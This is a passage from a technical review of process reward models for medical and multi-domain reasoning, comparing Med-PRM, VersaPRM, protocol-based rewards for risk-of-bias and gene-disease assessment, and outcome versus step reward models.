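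MedS3's PRM had beaten a plain vote in its developers' own tests, where it scored answers from the policy it was trained with. Here it scored answers from a different policy. Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning* that PRMs often do worse in that situation. Their paper is a follow-up to Med-PRM and shares two of its authors.

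Med-PRM differs from the two rollout PRMs in how its steps are labeled and in its use of retrieved documents. To separate these effects, Yun and colleagues trained a version with judge labels but no retrieval. It did better than the rollout PRMs, and adding retrieval improved it further, though the paper shows these results only as curves, without exact figures. The version without retrieval removes the documents from both the judge and the PRM's input, so it is unclear whether documents mainly improve the labels or mainly help the PRM score new traces.

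A PRM with access to textbooks also has an advantage over a vote among answers from a model without it. Sohn and colleagues compared voting with and without documents using a different policy, Qwen3-4B. A vote over 64 answers scored 74.8% on MedQA without documents and 76.7% with them. If Llama benefited as much, about half of Med-PRM's 3.4-point lead over voting might come from access to documents rather than from judging steps.

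### Diagnosis without answer options

Two further benchmarks ask for a diagnosis in free text. Both come from AgentClinic, where a model normally questions a simulated patient and orders tests. Yun and colleagues instead gave the model the clinical findings in a single question. One benchmark uses cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the other uses cases from MedQA. The reported percentages are consistent with 120 and 214 cases, respectively.

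| Method, with 64 answers from Llama | Journal cases | MedQA cases |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.83% | 71.96% |
| Plain vote | 49.17% | 75.23% |
| Best-of-64, soft rollout labels | 51.67% | 73.83% |
| Best-of-64, MedS3 | 49.17% | 78.04% |
| Best-of-64, Med-PRM | 57.50% | 76.64% |

On the journal cases, Med-PRM found ten more correct diagnoses than the vote. On the MedQA cases, it found three more than the vote and three fewer than MedS3's PRM. With UltraMedical as the policy, Med-PRM and the PRM trained on soft rollout labels tied on the journal cases and differed by one case on the MedQA cases. The evidence for an advantage on open-ended diagnosis therefore comes mostly from one policy and one set of 120 cases.

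Unlike best-of-N, voting requires matching diagnoses that are worded differently, and the paper does not explain how this was done. If "Graves' disease" and "autoimmune hyperthyroidism" were counted as different diagnoses, voting would look weaker than it is.

Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the training labels and also graded these answers. Yang and colleagues call a test circular when the same family of judges provides both the training reward and the final evaluation. The problem is milder here because Gemini compared each answer with a known diagnosis, which limits how much its biases can affect the grades. Having a model from another family grade the answers too would still have been an easy check.

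### A judge that knows the answer

The answer key helps the judge find errors it might otherwise miss, but it also makes it easy to grade a step by where it leads instead of whether it is sound. For example, a trace for the Graves' patient might propose ruling out an infection behind the eye before settling on a cause. A judge that knows the answer may mark this step as a mistake, even though a careful physician might reason the same way. Rollout labels make a similar mistake for a different reason, because they penalise sound steps that lead to wrong answers.

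The judge's prompt describes the traces as "wrong solutions", but the training set also contains traces with correct answers, and Yun and colleagues do not explain how they labelled those. If they used the same prompt, it described those traces incorrectly. If they instead marked every step in those traces as correct, they trained Med-PRM to accept errors that left the final answer correct, such as the invented TSH result in the thyroid trace.

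Medical documents would not necessarily expose it either. A textbook passage on thyroid disease will confirm that a raised TSH suggests an underactive thyroid, so step 2 agrees with the literature. The error is that nobody measured this patient's TSH, which can only be checked against the question. The judge did have the question, but its instructions mention logic and medical evidence, not made-up findings. Med-PRM cannot check findings in images at all because it reads only text. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) cites this limit to explain Med-PRM's weakness as a reward for image questions.

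*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words in the prompt could shift a judge's F1 score for finding errors in mathematics by 3 to 4 points. Yun and colleagues report one prompt and one judge, so it is unknown how much their labels would change with a different prompt or judge.

### Searching with the wrong trace

During training, the team used a reasoning trace that had reached the correct answer to search for documents. In use, the correct answer is unknown, so the system picks a trace at random. Llama gets about 31% of MedQA questions wrong, so roughly the same share of searches start from a trace that led to a wrong answer.

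If the random trace used as the search query for the thyroid patient ended in a diagnosis of depression, the search might return mostly passages about depression. Med-PRM would have little to check the hypothyroidism traces against. It might also score the depression traces higher, because in training the passages were usually about the right diagnosis, so traces that matched them were more likely to be correct. Yun and colleagues do not compare accuracy on questions where the query trace was right with accuracy on questions where it was wrong, a comparison that would show how much this matters.

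*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind. A model's first reasoning about a sick child favoured parvovirus, so the search focused on parvovirus and returned no evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

Their study also measured how often medical searches find useful passages. Medical experts checked the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing examination. Only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for an adequate answer. For the exam-style questions the share was 15.5%, and 37% of those questions had no useful passage. Like Med-PRM, the search used MedCPT, but its query was the question alone and its collection was much larger, including PubMed and Wikipedia. Med-PRM's smaller collections and longer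 query may work better.

Irrelevant passages can also reduce accuracy. In answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, 94.0% of statements were factual when the model cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. Med-PRM uses the same base model, but it scores steps instead of writing answers. Stronger models gained less from documents in Kim and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.4 became 2.6 points less accurate on exam questions with a standard search. A newer judge might therefore benefit only from better passages than Med-PRM's.

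Sohn and colleagues removed the mismatch between training and use. They always search with the question and the last two steps of the trace under review, so each step gets its own passages. They also measured how much the passages change a judge's opinion. Their judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gives a probability $p(1)$ that a step is correct and $p(0)$ that it is not, from which they compute a margin with and without passages:

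$$\Delta m = m_{\text{without}} - m_{\text{with}}, \qquad m = \ln p(1) - \ln p(0)$$

If passages raise the probability of "correct" from 0.60 to 0.95, the margin goes from 0.41 to 2.94 and the shift is −2.54. The shifts were larger in traces with correct answers than in those with wrong ones, especially on hard questions. Sohn and colleagues suggest that wrong traces often contain inconsistencies that a judge can detect without documents. If so, a system could save much of the work by searching only at some steps. In their tests, selective search sometimes matched the accuracy of searching every time.

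### Better answers as evidence of better step scores

Most of the evidence for Med-PRM concerns which answer it selects. The follow-up shows how loosely that is tied to the quality of the step scores. Sohn and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on their judge's labels and used it in several ways with the same policy, Qwen3-4B:

| How the scores choose an answer | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
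| Plain vote, scores not used | 74.8% |
| Lowest step score | 74.3% |
| Last step score | 75.7% |
| Highest step score | 77.5% |
| Mean step score | 77.6% |
| Scores guide the policy while it writes | 81.9% |

In the last row, the system keeps four partial traces at a time. The policy proposes 16 next steps for each, the PRM scores all 64 candidates, and the system keeps the four traces with the highest total scores. This stops a bad step before the policy builds on it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the method reached 82.3%, compared with 75.1% for a vote. Med-PRM's weighted vote had given 78.24% with the same policy.

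The PRM's weights are the same in all five rows that use it, but accuracy ranges from 74.3% to 81.9%. Using the lowest step score, as Med-PRM does, gives slightly lower accuracy here than a plain vote. Neither that row nor the last one shows whether the PRM judges steps well.

Comparisons between labels need the same caution. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on judge labels found more errors than the one trained on rollout labels but chose slightly worse answers. Med-PRM chooses better answers than the PRMs trained on rollout labels, so it plausibly judges steps better too, but that result doesn't measure step judgement. A direct test needs traces with the bad steps already marked, such as those Zheng and colleagues provide in MedPRMBench.

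## Reasoning steps that a written protocol can check

Med-PRM's step labels depend on a language model's judgment. Some biomedical work requires less judgment because it follows a published procedure that lists the questions to answer and the conclusion for each set of answers. A program can then check part of the reasoning. Two teams built rewards from such procedures in 2026, one for assessing clinical trials and one for assessing whether a gene causes a disease.

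### How reviewers judge the risk of bias

A systematic review combines the trials on a medical question. Reviewers first judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that the way researchers ran or reported the trial distorted its result. For example, if doctors can predict when the next patient will get the new drug, they may enrol healthier patients at those times, making the drug look better than it is.

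Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, recommends RoB 2 for assessing the risk of bias in randomised trials. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. In each domain, reviewers answer signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Some questions apply only after certain earlier answers. An algorithm then proposes a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can override if they give reasons. The overall verdict is at least as severe as the worst domain's.

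### One trial, step by step

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) builds a reward from such a procedure and calls it a Verifiable Process Reward Model (VPRM). A program compares the policy model's steps with stored labels, so the method involves no trained PRM despite its name.

The policy model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a trial report and works through a fixed list of steps for one domain. It names each step, picks one of a few permitted answers and finally gives a verdict. The published example is a 2015 trial of stem cell transplantation for Crohn's disease that had resisted other treatment. For randomisation, the rule goes through four steps in order and stops at the first answer that settles the verdict:

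| Step | Answer for this trial | Answer that would end the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the report describe the randomisation? | Reported | Not reported: moderate risk |
| 2. Was the method random? | Random (computer-generated) | Non-random: high risk |
| 3. Could anyone predict the sequence? | Unpredictable | Predictable: moderate risk |
| 4. Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? | None | Likely: high risk |

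None of the answers ends the assessment early, so the verdict is low risk. Oddly, a trial with unbalanced groups gets "high" if its sequence is unpredictable but only "moderate" if its sequence is predictable, because the rule then stops before checking for imbalance.

Each step $t$ earns a reward for its name and another for its answer, and the verdict earns its own reward:

$$r_t = w_t^{\text{name}} s_t^{\text{name}} + w_t^{\text{answer}} s_t^{\text{answer}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + r_{\text{verdict}}$$

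Each score $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the match with the stored label. The paper does not give the weights $w$. If they are all 0.5 and a correct verdict earns 1, three possible traces for the Crohn's trial score as follows:

| Trace | Names | Answers | Verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, verdict "low" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Step 3 "predictable", verdict "moderate" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
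| Step 3 "predictable", verdict "low" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The third trace contradicts itself but receives a higher reward than the second, which follows the rule. The formula compares the model's verdict with the reviewers' verdict, not with the model's own steps, so it encourages consistency only indirectly.

The policy learns from these totals through GRPO. Pronesti and colleagues prove that correct traces get a positive advantage on average, provided that they earn more than incorrect ones on average. If a share $p$ of traces is correct, and correct and incorrect traces earn $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ on average, the average reward is $m = p\mu_c + (1-p)\mu_i$, so

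$$\mu_c - m = (1-p)(\mu_c - \mu_i) > 0$$

The same proof covers a reward for the verdict alone, so it is no argument for rewarding steps.

### A deterministic check of labels from a language model

The training set has 3,425 examples, each pairing one trial report and one domain with the reviewers' verdict. The reviewers had not recorded answers to these steps, so Llama 3.1 405B wrote them, using a prompt that included the verdict and an instruction to justify it. The comparison during training is deterministic, but the labels are still a language model's interpretation of the trial, as in Med-PRM. If a reviewer misjudged a trial or overrode the usual rule, Llama still had to produce answers that led to that verdict.

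Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of these traces. They found every trace coherent and 96.7% of the answers correct, which would be about two errors in 60. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and trained reviewers might have been stricter.

The project also uses six domains from Cochrane's older tool and adds three more, instead of using RoB 2's five. Reviewers using the older tool judged each domain directly, without an algorithm, so the team apparently wrote most of the decision rules itself.

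### What the step rewards added

The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Each cell gives accuracy and then macro-F1.

| Model | CochraneForest (1,846 examples) | RoBBR Cochrane (906) | RoBBR Non-Cochrane (2,489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 32.9 / 31.6 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 36.4 / 34.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 67.1 / 49.8 | 59.5 / 51.0 | 48.8 / 44.2 |
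| Qwen, verdict reward only | 81.5 / 70.2 | 63.1 / 58.0 | 56.8 / 45.1 |
| Qwen, verdict and step rewards | 87.9 / 76.7 | 65.2 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 47.2 |

The abstract reports up to 20% higher F1 than leading models. In the table, GPT-OSS-120B has the highest F1 of the models not trained on the task. Qwen, which was trained on it, leads GPT-OSS-120B by 26.9 points on CochraneForest, 7.5 on RoBBR Cochrane and 3.0 on RoBBR Non-Cochrane. The other models were only prompted, and none of them is current.

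The fairer comparison is with the verdict reward alone, over which the step rewards add the 6.5 points in the abstract on CochraneForest, but only 0.5 and 2.1 points on the other sets. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, they add 3.3, 3.5 and 1.7 points. The gain is therefore always positive but usually small. The CochraneForest result also needs caution because the team built its training corpus from CochraneForest and an extension of it, and does not report removing the test trials. Overlap between the training and test data could help explain why accuracy is so much higher on this set.

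The ablations, also on CochraneForest, show which parts of the reward matter. The figures are macro-F1.

| Reward for the steps | Verdict also rewarded | Verdict not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 31.6 (untrained) |
| Names only | 71.8 | 32.3 |
| Names and answers | 76.7 | 35.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from checking the answers, since following the right sequence of steps adds only 1.6 points. Without the verdict reward, training hardly helps, even though a model with the right answers only has to apply the rule to reach the verdict. The policy may never have learned that rule, because the prompt lists the steps and permitted answers but leaves it out. A program could have worked out the verdict from the steps, but the team doesn't report trying this.

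Pronesti and colleagues also replaced the stored labels with scores from language models while keeping the verdict reward. F1 was 56.1 with a prompted GPT-OSS judge and 53.4 with Med-PRM. They describe both as improvements on the verdict reward alone, but their tables give an F1 of 70.2 for that reward. Med-PRM was at a disadvantage because the original version reads about 4,000 tokens, while these trial reports average almost 13,000. Still, the result shows that adding a poorly suited step reward can be worse than using no step reward.

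Coherence is the share of traces whose verdict matches the one the rule gives for the model's own answers:

$$\text{Coherence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{v}_i = D(\hat{\ell}_{i,1},\dots,\hat{\ell}_{i,T})\big]$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the verdict, the $\hat{\ell}$ are the answers and $D$ is the rule. The trained model reached 89.5% coherence, while the best untrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 50.7%. The prompt leaves out the rule, so the untrained models may have scored low simply because they did not know it. The paper gives no coherence figure for the model trained only on verdicts, so we can't tell how much the step rewards contributed. It also reports that 75.0% of traces were both coherent and correct, which is inconsistent with its other two figures, since 89.5% coherence and 87.9% accuracy imply at least 77.4%.

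### Consulting the right evidence about a gene

In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for looking for evidence in the right places. Their task comes from ClinGen, a resource whose expert panels decide how strongly the literature links a gene to a disease. The panels follow a standard operating procedure and choose one of five classes: definitive, strong, moderate, limited or no known relationship.

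The procedure sorts experimental evidence into six categories: biochemical function, protein interaction, gene expression, altered function in cells, model systems such as animals, and rescue, where restoring the gene reverses the defect. Each category has its own sub-agent, a language model with a separate prompt. A supervisor model reads the abstracts and assigns articles to sub-agents. The sub-agents read the full text and report their findings, and the supervisor then chooses the class.

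The outcome reward depends on how many ranks separate the chosen class $y$ from the panel's class $y^*$:

$$R_{\text{out}} = 4\,\big(1 - 0.5\,|\text{rank}(y) - \text{rank}(y^*)|\big)$$

An exact match earns 4, a neighbouring class 2 and the opposite end of the scale −4. The process reward compares the supervisor's calls $C$ with the calls $C^*$ that match the evidence the panel recorded:

$$s = \frac{2\,|C \cap C^*|}{|C| + |C^*|}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \text{clip}\big(8s^3 - 4 - 0.5\,n_{\text{err}},\; -4,\; 4\big)$$

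A call counts only if both the sub-agent and the article are right, and $n_{\text{err}}$ is the number of malformed calls. Cubing $s$ makes the reward strict, so it stays negative until $s$ reaches about 0.79. The combined reward is the average of the two. (The printed formula multiplies this average by 4 again, which contradicts its stated range of −4 to 4.)

One test case concerns the gene *OCRL* and Lowe syndrome, a disorder that affects the eyes, brain and kidneys. The only article describes zebrafish without the working gene, and a rescue experiment in which restoring it repaired much of the damage. The right calls are therefore model systems and rescue. Four possible traces that all end in the correct class, "definitive", would earn:

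| Sub-agents called | $s$ | Outcome reward | Process reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model systems and rescue | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Model systems only | 0.67 | 4 | −1.63 | 1.19 |
| All six | 0.50 | 4 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.00 | 4 | −4.00 | 0.00 |

With the outcome reward alone, GRPO would not favour any of these traces over the others. The process reward separates them, but it penalises calling all six sub-agents more than missing the rescue experiment. A curator might want the larger penalty for missing the experiment, because an unnecessary call wastes only computing time. A call also counts as a mistake if it finds real evidence that the panel did not record.

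The test set contains 220 gene–disease pairs from eight panels whose records the team kept out of training.

| Supervisor | Training reward | Correct class | Exactly the right calls | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 31.4% | 18.6% | 0.353 |
| | Outcome | 78.6% | 11.4% | 0.184 |
| | Combined | 75.0% | 39.5% | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.417 |
| | Outcome | 73.2% | 8.2% | 0.392 |
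| | Combined | 73.2% | 45.5% | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 0.469 |
| | Outcome | 70.5% | 12.7% | 0.396 |
| | Combined | 71.8% | 45.9% | 0.542 |

Outcome-only training made the supervisors much better at naming the class but worse at finding the evidence for it. The combined reward reversed much of the decline in finding evidence without consistently changing classification accuracy. The abstract reports 75.0% accuracy and an evidence F1 of 0.520 for the 4B system, but those figures come from different runs. The 75.0% comes from a version with fine-tuned sub-agents, whose F1 was 0.512.

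The supervisor often named the right class while collecting the wrong evidence, possibly because it had learned which classes are common. Lee and colleagues don't report how often a system would be right if it always gave the most common class. Panels also weigh genetic evidence, such as variants found in patients, which the project left out. A zebrafish article can therefore support the classification of *OCRL* as "definitive" but can't fully explain it.

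A single model that did the whole task scored higher than the multi-agent system. At 4B parameters, with the combined reward, it named the correct class 78.6% of the time and had an evidence F1 of 0.557. Its process reward covered the detailed evidence types directly, while the supervisor's covered only the calls. Lee and colleagues still favour the multi-agent system because each sub-agent writes a separate report that a curator can inspect and update.

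### Following the procedure with wrong answers

In the *OCRL* case, the single model first wrote that the paper mentions rescue experiments and then that the abstract does not. It left rescue experiments off its list, so the process reward would catch the omission. If it had listed them, the check would have passed the trace despite the contradiction.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, measured how far following a procedure gets a model. They tested ten models on 626 RoB 2 assessments from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent:

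| Check | Share passed |
|---|---|
| Answers or skips each conditional question as required | 98.9% |
| Domain verdict matches the rule for the model's own answers | 87.6% |
| Overall verdict follows from the domain verdicts | 99.6% |
| Whole assessment has no inconsistency | 45.1% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low last figure to errors that build up over many steps. Most of the shortfall comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where only 58.5% of verdicts matched the rule, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four. In their example from that domain, Gemini's answers were that patients and staff knew who got which treatment, that no deviations resulted and that the analysis was appropriate. Its verdict was "low risk", but the benchmark's rule gives "some concerns". The example is debatable, because it is hard to see what the concern about deviations would be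 if there were none.

These checks measure consistency, and a consistent assessment can still be wrong. When a program applied the rule to the models' own answers, its domain verdicts agreed with the experts' only 51% to 71% of the time across eight models. For Gemini the figure was 70.8%, slightly better than the 67.9% for its direct verdicts. Another count in the same paper suggests that the direct verdicts were better, since only Gemini's direct verdict was right in 635 of 2,769 cases and only the rule's was right in 170. The two results conflict, but in both, many verdicts were wrong even though the program applied the rule perfectly, so the answers must often differ from the experts'.

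Some of those answers require judgement. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a large trial by an experienced unit that doesn't report how it concealed allocation. A reviewer may reasonably answer "probably yes" when asked whether allocation was concealed, even though the text contains nothing to check. Experts also disagree. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters apply the tool independently and found low agreement. Rewarding a model for matching one team's answers will therefore sometimes penalise a defensible reading.

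Even checking a citation can require judgement. Huang and colleagues count a correct verdict as a "blind guess" if the model's supporting sentences overlap too little with the experts'. One such case concerned missing data in a skin disease trial. The expert sentence gives the number of patients the trial planned to recruit, while Gemini cited sentences on how the researchers filled in missing data and whom they analysed. Gemini's sentences seem at least as relevant.

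### Which clinical tasks have a procedure

The best candidates for checking against a written protocol are tasks in which experts assess published evidence using fixed criteria. *ROBINS-I V2*, a tool developed by a group led by Jonathan Sterne and Julian Higgins for assessing non-randomised studies, now has algorithms that turn answers to its questions into proposed verdicts. Lee and colleagues point to a similar protocol for deciding whether a genetic finding warrants medical action.

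A written protocol can rarely check the steps of a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues expect that diagnosis would need rules based on probabilities and expert consensus, and Pronesti and colleagues accept that their method may not suit tasks without well-defined steps. Treatment choices for a patient with several diseases are also hard to check, because the guidelines for those diseases may conflict.

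A program can still check parts of a diagnostic trace. In the thyroid case, a text search would show that the question contains no TSH result, which is enough to reject step 2. Step 1 interprets the symptoms, so checking it needs medical judgement. For steps like this, the training methods MRPO and FaithMed rely on a language model to judge them.

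## Scoring steps against scoring whole answers across many domains

Programs cannot check most medical reasoning against a protocol, so developers train PRMs to score it. They usually compare these PRMs with voting or with other PRMs, which does not show whether scoring steps works better than scoring whole answers. In October 2025, a group at KAIST in South Korea and Microsoft Research Asia tested this directly and found that step scores had no advantage in choosing answers across 14 subjects, including health and biology. Their experiment reuses data from VersaPRM, an earlier project with more promising results.

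### VersaPRM and labels for fourteen subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first took PRMs trained only on mathematics and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 traces per question, and each PRM weighted a trace's vote by the lowest score it gave any step in that trace. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, one of the strongest, improved on an unweighted vote by 4.8 points in mathematics but by only 0.3 in biology and 0.1 in health.

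The team then made training data for all 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote traces for 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. The team gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B the correct answers and had it look for the first bad step in each trace. They counted the steps before it as correct and discarded everything after it. To make VersaPRM, they trained a mathematics PRM further on these 84,098 traces.

| Subject | Plain vote | Qwen mathematics PRM | VersaPRM |
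|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | 67.20% | 68.87% |
| Law | 35.93% | 36.28% | 43.86% |
| Biology | 75.38% | 75.69% | 80.00% |
| Health | 63.36% | 63.50% | 65.50% |
| All 14 subjects | 57.15% | 58.17% | 61.22% |

The gain over voting is about six of the 130 biology questions and three of the 140 health questions. Variety in the training data seems to matter, because a PRM trained on a random sample of all subjects beat one trained on an equally large sample of mathematics alone. Adding 73,829 deliberate errors to the training data did not help significantly.

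Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of the automatic labels by hand. They agreed with 83% of the "no error" verdicts and 70% of the "error" verdicts, and estimated that about three quarters of the traces have the right label. When the labeller's instructions left out the answer key and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the traces it had first labelled "no error" fell from 83% to 7%.

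VersaPRM's rivals in these tests were votes and other PRMs. An ORM trained on the same traces might have gained just as much.

### Four kinds of reward model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, supplied that missing comparison and added a second one. A discriminative reward model reads a trace and outputs a score at once. A generative one first writes out its checking, then gives a verdict. Either kind can learn from outcomes or from steps, which makes four types:

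| Type | Learns from | Output for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | Whether the answer matches the key | One score |
| Discriminative PRM | Step labels up to the first error | A score per step, of which the lowest counts |
| Generative ORM | Written checks whose verdict matches the key | A written check, then "Yes" or "No" |
| Generative PRM | Written checks that match the step labels | A verdict per step up to the first error, then "Yes" or "No" |

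To turn a written verdict into a score, the team sampled ten checks per trace and averaged the probability of "Yes" as against "No".

The generative ORM also reads the steps, since its prompt tells it to verify the solution step by step. "Outcome" refers only to how the team selected its training examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the example checks, and the team discarded any whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. If a check flagged the invented TSH result in the thyroid trace and concluded "No", the filter would discard it because hypothyroidism is the right answer. The filter would keep a check that missed the invented result and concluded "Yes".

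All four types started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and used VersaPRM's questions, traces and step labels. Each type then picked one of 16 answers from each of five policy models. These models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none is current.

### The generative ORM came first

| Policy model | Plain vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
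|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.35% | 61.13% | 60.32% | 65.29% | 59.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.54% | 64.93% | 64.88% | 69.96% | 64.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.01% | 61.93% | 61.27% | 64.59% | 62.22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.51% | 67.96% | 68.02% | 70.06% | 67.44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.04% | 72.18% | 72.63% | 76.02% | 73.79% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM leads the runner-up by 2 to 5 points with every policy model, and the other three types tie on average. The abstract calls the generative PRM "not competitive", which fits smaller samples better. When choosing among four answers, the generative PRM averages 60.9%, against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM, but it catches up with them when choosing among 16.

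The paper reports results for individual subjects in graphs, without exact figures. Lee and colleagues report that the generative ORM beat voting in all 14 subjects, including health and biology, and never fell notably behind another type of reward model. But the health test has only 140 questions, so an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and small differences between types on that test mean little.

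They also tested the trained models on MedQA, where both generative types clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on answers from SmolLM3, and the two did about equally well on answers from Gemma. So on the medical exam, whether a model wrote out its check mattered more than whether it scored outcomes or steps. The team left out the other three policy models because they did worse than random guessing on MedQA and a law exam. Those low scores are strange, since Yun and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 69% on MedQA, and they may point to a fault in how the team prompted the models or read their answers.

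The generative ORM took the lead but was much slower, at 0.0571 seconds per trace, more than 100 times as long as either discriminative type. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes ten checks of an 8-billion-parameter model's answer may also partly be solving the question afresh. Comparing the answers it selects with those it gives when solving the questions itself would show how much of the gain comes from that.

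### How false alarms accumulate

Trace length is one of the paper's two explanations for the PRMs' results. A PRM that rejects a trace over a single bad step has more chances to reject a good trace when the trace is longer.

Suppose the PRM wrongly flags a correct step with probability $e$. A correct step then passes with probability $1-e$. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and a flawless trace of $n$ steps escapes without a false alarm with probability

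$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Steps in a flawless trace | $e = 0.02$ | $e = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A PRM that accepts 98% of correct steps still rejects more than half of flawless 40-step traces. To accept 90% of them, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.3% of correct steps.

Choosing among traces for the same question is less reliable when they differ in length, because a short wrong trace can score better than a long correct one. For example, a five-step trace may contain one error, which the PRM catches 70% of the time. If the PRM wrongly flags each correct step with probability $e = 0.02$, this trace passes with probability 0.3 × 0.98⁴ = 0.28, compared with 0.45 for a flawless 40-step trace. At $e = 0.05$, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.13, so the flawed trace is more likely to pass.

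Real errors are not independent. A PRM that knows little about a rare disease may flag every step that names it. Dependence leaves the average number of false alarms at $ne$, which is 0.8 for 40 steps at $e = 0.02$, but changes how they spread over traces. If they always come together, 2% of traces contain nothing but false alarms and 98% escape, however long they are. If no trace ever gets more than one, 80% of traces contain one and only 20% escape. In general,

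$$\max(0,\; 1-ne) \;\le\; P(\text{no false alarm}) \;\le\; 1-e$$

The figure of 0.45, which assumes independent errors, lies between these limits. Errors are more likely to cluster, so the formula probably overstates how many long traces a PRM loses. Most of the losses would then be on particular questions, such as those about rare diseases.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for a PRM that multiplies its step scores. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithm of that product and the logarithm of the true probability that the trace is correct. Then

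$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,n$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of the random errors in the steps' log scores. The proof assumes that only errors within $k$ steps of each other are correlated, and that their covariance is never below $-\rho$, which limits how far they can cancel. If $\sigma^2$ exceeds $2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to length. Positive correlation increases this error, but in the simpler calculation it lets more flawless traces pass.

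The theorem is less relevant to the experiment than it seems, because the experiment's discriminative PRM used the lowest score, not the product. The matching theorem for ORMs gives a limit that does not depend on length, but it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has such a limit.

The measurements support the length explanation only for the generative PRM. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average trace length and the gain over voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. With so few subjects, only the first correlation differs clearly from zero. Med-PRM and MedS3's PRM are both discriminative, and Med-PRM's training traces have at most nine steps, so accumulated false alarms should affect it little. They could matter much more for reasoning models that write dozens of steps.

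### Traces that recover from a mistake

Long traces also give a model more room to correct itself. VersaPRM's labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them never learns to recognize a recovery. MedS3's label was meant to allow for such corrections. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues used traces from ProcessBench, a mathematics test with human step labels, that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. These make up 15.3% of the test's traces. Both PRM types did badly on them, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

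But "badly" here means failing to predict that the final answer is right. The thyroid trace with the invented TSH result also has a wrong step and a right answer, and it never corrects the error. A PRM that rejected this trace would score worse on the test, even though it had correctly caught the error. To count only real recoveries, someone would have to label which traces correct the mistake and which reach the right answer without correcting it.

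The ORMs weren't simply recognising right answers. When the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other traces, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply.

### Noisy labels and missing long traces

The paper's other explanation is that automatic step labels contain many mistakes. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K and found that the discriminative PRM performed much worse, while the generative PRM's performance changed little. Random flips are milder than an automatic labeller's mistakes, though, because a language model tends to repeat the same mistake.

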